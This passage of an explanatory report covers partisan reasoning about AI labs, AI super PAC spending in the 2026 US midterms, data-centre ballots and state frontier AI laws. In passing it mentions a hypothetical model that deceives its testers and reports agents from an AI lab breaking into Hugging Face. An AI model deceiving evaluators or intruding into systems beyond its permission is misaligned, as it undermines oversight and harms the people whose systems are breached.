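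Other recent work also suggests that partisan bias is weaker than is often assumed. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* found in two large experiments that party labels mattered less when people knew what a policy contained, but that thinking harder made no difference by itself. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that earlier studies don't justify the claim that partisan motivated reasoning is everywhere or inevitable.

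Motives matter in some settings. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises four older experiments with 8,558 people. In one, participants agreed more with their party about an energy law if they expected to have to justify their party membership afterwards. In another, people followed their party on oil drilling and immigration only when they had read that the two parties were far apart.

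This matters for AI because the parties have only recently begun to take sides. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American state legislators, found broad support in both parties for early AI policy, partly because neither party had an established position for its members to follow. *Support for AI Development* shows Republicans becoming more favourable than Democrats from December 2024, a month after Trump's election. By 2026 OpenAI also had a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats.

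The timing could mean that people take their views from their party. It could also mean that some Democrats trusted AI companies under President Biden's supervision but don't trust them under Trump's. If the gap widens as the parties' positions become clearer, both explanations will still fit.

### Experiments with names on AI

The closest experiment so far is about politicians who use AI, not companies that build it. For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents in the United States that June through the survey site Prolific. They did not try to match the sample to the US population. One group read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively, another read about Republican candidates doing so, and a control group read nothing.

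After reading about their own party's deception, both Democrats and Republicans saw more of a breach of campaign norms, but they didn't rate the party significantly lower than the control group did. Jungherr and colleagues interpret this as partisan loyalty and motivated reasoning. That is only partly convincing, because loyalty can't explain why independents and the offending party's opponents didn't rate it significantly lower either. Opinions of the two parties may be so settled that one short text can't shift them, or people may assume that both parties cheat.

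Readers seem to have blamed the technology more than the politicians. In the control group, 28% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans wanted to stop the development and use of powerful AI immediately, at least temporarily. Support for this rose significantly among Democrats after they read about the deception, whichever party was responsible. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 1,985 people, found a similar rise, from 29% to 38%.

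Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, came close to testing how the names of people in the AI dispute affect voters' judgement. For the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes preemption, they showed American voters statements by five public figures without saying who made them.

| Unnamed speaker | Gist of the statement | Agreed |
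|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must use moral judgement | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster science | 38% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Hiding the names was a good way to find out how people react to the words. But no group saw the same statements with the names on, so the survey can't show how many Democrats would still agree with Hawley's statement if they knew it was his, or how many Republicans would stop agreeing with Altman's if it had someone else's name on it.

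Several respondents complained that the survey's questions were biased in favour of the AI industry, and one called the researchers "clearly biased pro-AI". Toscano and Stone take this as evidence that they hadn't slanted the survey against AI. But people who hate AI could equally have experienced neutral questions as hostile, in which case their complaints are weak evidence about the questions.

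### The experiment that would test the labs

No published experiment seems to have attached different labs' names to the same conduct. One could do it by adapting Little and Nunnari's design:

1. A week beforehand, ask people how much they trust each lab.
2. Describe one act in detail. For example, a lab finds that its new model deceives testers, delays the release by six weeks and loses a stated amount of revenue.
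3. Tell half of the participants that the lab is Anthropic and the other half that it is OpenAI.
4. Within each half, reveal the name before the details to some people and after the details to the rest.
5. Ask everyone whether the lab acted responsibly.

If people judge OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic whether they see the company's name before or after the details, they may just be using what they know about OpenAI's record. If the difference is larger when the name comes first, the name has probably changed how they read the details. A second version of the experiment should describe something bad, such as a broken promise, because a biased person would excuse a favourite as well as find fault with a rival. Researchers could also create a financial motive by giving a random half of the participants a few Anthropic shares beforehand.

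Such an experiment would have to be large. The design has four groups, so with *n* people in each and a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, the standard error of the order effect is

√(4 × 0.25 / *n*) = 1 / √*n*

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. An effect of 5 percentage points, roughly what Little and Nunnari found for arguing, would therefore require

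*n* = (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 3,100

people in each group, or about 12,500 in total. Using a rating scale and having each person judge several cases would bring that down.

Researchers can't save money by replacing the participants with chatbots. Pate and colleagues ran their four experiments on ten language models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, and no model's answers closely matched the pattern in the human answers.

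The public may also be the wrong group to test. Many voters have never heard of Anthropic, so its name would affect them no more than an invented one. People who work for the labs, invest in them or campaign about them are the most likely to have a strong motive. There are too few of them for an experiment with 12,500 participants, but a smaller one could have each person judge 20 or 30 invented cases.

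### Would they judge a rival the same way?

Without such an experiment, anyone can apply a rough test by asking whether a person would judge an act the same way if a lab they felt differently about had done it. Little and Nunnari's second experiment suggests that people who argue in public need this test most, whatever side they are on. Little and Nunnari speculate that motivated reasoning may do more harm among activists and politicians than among ordinary voters.

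A fair test for accelerationists is whether they would react the same way to the same action by a different government. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz seem to have said little in public about the order against Fable, but it is hard to imagine them staying quiet if a Democratic president had done the same to a company they had invested in. Dean Ball does better on this test, because he criticised the order despite having served under Trump.

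Investors can check for motivated reasoning by asking whether they would judge another company the same way. Someone who agrees with Sacks about Anthropic ought to be at least as critical of OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing, because a licence can keep competitors out more effectively than a safety test can. It isn't always obvious which opinion serves a shareholder's interests. Anthropic's shareholders gain if its warnings make its models sound powerful, and lose if the same warnings lead to strict regulation. Anyone who blames an investor's opinion on their portfolio should first work out which opinion would benefit that portfolio.

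Employees' interests are clearer and can be very large. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, someone who owned 0.001% of the company would have $15 million, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost them $1.5 million. Anthropic's dropped promise to pause is a good case for them to consider. Anthropic dropped it because stopping alone would help less careful rivals, a reason any lab could give. An employee who accepts that reason from Anthropic should also accept it from OpenAI or Meta, or explain what makes Anthropic different. Saying that its people mean well is not enough, because employees at the other labs would say the same about theirs.

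Anthropic's employees and early investors disagree about how firmly the company promised to stay behind the frontier. Each group remembers the version that suits it, as Kunda's theory would predict, but the two groups may also have heard different things from different people.

For safety advocates with ties to a lab, the nearest thing to a natural experiment came in 2024, when the public learned that OpenAI, and then two months later Anthropic, had used agreements that silenced departing staff. An advocate who was outraged at OpenAI but made allowances for Anthropic should be able to point to a difference in the terms or in how the companies responded, and there may well be one. If the only difference is that the advocate has friends at Anthropic or hopes for a grant from its staff, the leniency is motivated reasoning.

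Committed critics can be biased too, even if they have no money at stake. They have reputations and readers, and many have spent years saying that a particular company can't be trusted. The signers of the Center for AI Safety's November statement against Anthropic could usefully ask what they would have written if Anthropic's agents, rather than OpenAI's, had broken into Hugging Face. One critic of Anthropic wrote at the top of a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was not a balanced analysis, so readers at least knew to look elsewhere for the other side.

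No two acts are identical, so someone who fails the test can always find a difference to point to. A lab's record is also a legitimate reason to read its latest act differently, as the believer and the doubter did. But people can decide in advance which differences matter, and Kunda's finding about timing suggests that this would help more than promising to be fair afterwards. The Anthropic employee who wrote down which actions by the company would make him resign has done something like this, although nobody else can check the list unless he publishes it.

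### Why a motive doesn't make a claim false

Suppose an investor in an AI company says its newest model is safe. He would make money if people believed him, so he would probably say it whether or not it was true. If he is 90% likely to say it in either case, his statement is no evidence of safety. Someone who thought the model 60% likely to be safe should still think so after hearing him.

When someone who owns shares in an AI company says its model is safe, many people go beyond discounting the statement and treat it as a sign that the model is dangerous. That would be right only if the shareholder were more likely to say this about a dangerous model than about a safe one. This is sometimes true of people with something to hide, but owning shares doesn't imply it. A motive makes someone's word less informative without making it evidence for the opposite.

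It also affects only claims that people have to take on trust. If the investor publishes test results that others can repeat, what matters is whether they get the same results. Nvidia profits when more people run open-weight models, but that doesn't affect whether Hugging Face needed one to investigate the break-in. Someone who wants to refute the accelerationists' argument about lives lost to delay has to dispute the number of lives or the size of the risk, because Andreessen's investments in AI don't show that either is wrong.

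Ignoring everyone with a motive would be impractical. Most of the people who know best what the next models can do have wealth that depends on those models, and many of the outsiders who study the labs closely rely on donors with strong views. Readers can instead give more weight to what these people say against their own interests. Evan Hubinger's doubt that Anthropic is on track to make future models safe is more informative than a colleague's praise of the company would be, and praise of Anthropic is more informative when it comes from an OpenAI shareholder than from an Anthropic shareholder.

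## Do these attitudes change elections and laws?

Most Americans have wanted more regulation of AI for years, but by late November 2026 Congress had not passed a law setting safety rules for frontier labs. In October, Agsten and Bruine de Bruin surveyed 2,980 people for *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) and found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Even among Republicans, whose party controlled Congress and the White House, 68% agreed.

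### Popular, but not a priority

Politicians can ignore a popular demand if few people would change their vote over it. Suppose that 70% of a senator's supporters want an AI bill she opposes. She loses 1.4% of her votes if one in 50 of those people would stop voting for her over the bill, and 14% if one in five would. A poll that measures only support for the bill would give the same result in both cases.

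Before the midterms, Pew had voters rank 16 issues by importance, and AI came 11th and the economy first, according to *美国中期选举* (Huang, 2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Gallup found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

AI seems to have mattered to most voters without being among their top concerns. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but someone who says this of one issue can presumably say it of several others. Voters in the same poll were most concerned with economics, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026).

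AI companies have far more at stake in any one bill than the average voter. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot to gain organise more easily than large groups whose members each gain a little. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. Some of that money supported stricter rules, but an AI company favoured those rules too.

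Bills are also easy to block in Congress. A federal law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. The industry consistently demands preemption of state laws, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Safety groups don't want to give up those laws in exchange for a weak federal one. Each side has been able to block the other's bill but not pass its own. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats held the governorship and both houses of the legislature, all passed frontier AI laws.

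### Who spent the money?

Leading the Future, the main industry network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Three other groups campaigned for tougher rules or against candidates friendly to the industry. The table uses Gage's figures from official filings up to 6 November.

| Group | Main backers | Reported spending | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million each, the Brockmans jointly) | $27.9 million, probably including allies | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and two competitive House races, but won safe seats and Florida's 25th district |
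| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million) and some of its staff | $44.4 million for all three groups and their allies | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions | Included above | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Probably Democratic donors | Included above | All six of its targets lost |

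The industry's opponents therefore reported spending more than it did. But Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, which leaves up to $80 million of its original money to be explained. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, says the network routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Overheads and unpaid pledges could account for some of the rest.

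The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for a New York House seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores, the industry's main target, lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was no friendlier to the industry. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres.

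Bores probably owed some of his prominence to the attacks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Other legislators could still have taken the result as a warning that writing an AI bill might bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent only about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, had already used that tactic. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake gives small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway, which earns goodwill and improves its record. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

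### Would those candidates have lost anyway?

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. It spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to press reports. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

Republicans did badly in general that night, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a defeat like that is weak evidence of what voters think about AI. In 23 races, Gage's summary of the results names a candidate whom one of the AI groups had supported or opposed. Guessing from party alone that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have given the right result in 21 of them. The two exceptions were Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman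 from Los Angeles. Ricketts, whom Public First supported, won against a main opponent who was an independent. Gomez, whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, lost.

The record of the two populist groups is less impressive than it looks for the same reason. They count 11 defeats out of 11, but both opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so they had ten targets, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing in such a year, and the results were independent, all nine would lose 39% of the time. With a 70% chance each, all nine would lose 4% of the time. But the results weren't independent, because a national swing moves many seats together, so the chance of all nine losing was higher.

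Public First's results are more informative because it supported candidates in both parties. Most of the Republicans it supported lost, though they should have done better than other Republicans if voters had mainly been punishing candidates friendly to the AI industry. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat the Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First. A proper test would compare the swing in districts that saw a lot of advertising about AI with the swing in similar districts that didn't.

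Many voters may not have known what a candidate thought about AI. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Two of the AI-funded ads appealed to voters on grounds other than AI. One, from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and the other called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

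Democratic campaigns talked about technology companies. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with ads on the subject, compared with two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them, so it has a reason to make the trend look important. Still, campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so many must have found that these messages tested well. The most common theme linked Big Tech and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, which suggests AI worked best as part of a complaint voters already had. One ad in North Carolina attacked a Republican for accepting help from an AI super PAC.

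Observers mostly agree that AI changed few election results, which Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, call an uncontroversial early verdict. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democratic victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Both could be true if AI added a little to a general anger that was already turning voters against Republicans.

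The industry's network has not conceded that voters rejected its position. Leading the Future said it was committed to a "multi-cycle effort" and pointed to the 2028 elections. It could also fairly argue that almost any group supporting Republicans in close races would have lost most of them. But Sam Altman had said in October, before anyone voted, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

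### What were people voting on when they voted on data centres?

Voters had a more direct say in local ballots on data centres, and 40 of the 41 measures went against the industry. The measures were spread across ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large data-centre companies that want tax breaks.

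The 41 places weren't a random sample of the country, because a measure usually gets on the ballot only where people are already angry about a project. But exit polls also found that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

Most of the anger seems to be about local effects. Huang's article lists worries about the environment, household energy bills, life near the site, jobs and tax revenue. In the article, Ben Green of the University of Michigan says voters talk about these effects because they are concrete. Perry's conditions also make more sense as protection for residents than as an attempt to slow down AI.

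Local costs such as noise and water use can't explain all the opposition to data centres, though. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in October about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own community. Some people who oppose distant data centres may expect them to raise electricity prices nationally, but others probably dislike AI or the companies behind it. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% of Americans didn't trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest over data centres, compared with 59% for the national government.

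The votes could slow AI down regardless of why people cast them. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

### The fight over state laws

The debate in Congress over preempting state AI laws shows how the industry's bargaining position has changed. In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws into a budget bill, without offering federal rules in exchange. The Senate removed the moratorium almost unanimously that July. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Republican leaders revived the effort a few months later but failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

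President Trump then signed the December 2025 order, which prepared for lawsuits and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the government still has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The draft bill of June 2026 offered more to the states' defenders. It would block fewer state rules for a shorter time and add some federal duties in exchange. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since moved closer to the states' side.

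Preemption would most affect laws in three states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' requirements.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, while Anthropic endorsed it.
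- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Industry lobbying preceded amendments that weakened it, and Leading the Future then campaigned against Bores.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028. The national rulebook that Leading the Future wants would override it along with the other two.

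Public opinion probably made these laws easier to pass, but the laws are milder than many voters say they want. None requires developers to pass an outside safety test before releasing a model, although most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported such a requirement. California's governor had already vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

### Will the new Congress act?

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doesn't think AI decided the election, but he expects the result to have a large effect on AI policy. He predicts that in the first months of 2027 Congress will pass a stronger bill than Trahan's FRONTIER Act, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. His reasons are that Democrats now have large majorities and that members of Congress will be less afraid of industry super PACs.

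Trump could still veto a bill to regulate AI. On the morning after the election, Democrats looked likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With that many seats, they would need four Republican senators to force a vote. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and said in September that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Hashim thinks the defeat might make Trump reconsider, but that is the least certain part of the forecast.

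Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect Democrats to split over AI because so many different kinds of Democrats won. A member whose district has a new data centre and strong building unions may want something very different from a member whose voters have just banned a data centre.

Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She co-wrote the main bill, so this reading of the election suits her, and the economy mattered more to voters. But legislators act on what they think voters meant. If enough of her colleagues believe that opposing AI rules loses seats, the election could lead to a law even though few people based their vote on AI.

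### The British comparison

Strong public support for regulating AI hasn't been enough in Britain either. In a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The Labour government had promised in July 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

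British campaigners had more success over copyright. In December 2024 the government said it preferred to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Musicians, authors and film-makers organised against the plan, and only about 3% of those who answered the consultation's survey chose it. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. People who answer consultations aren't typical of the public, and many of these respondents had livelihoods at stake. That is probably why ministers listened to them sooner than to the larger number of people who only told pollsters they wanted some rules.
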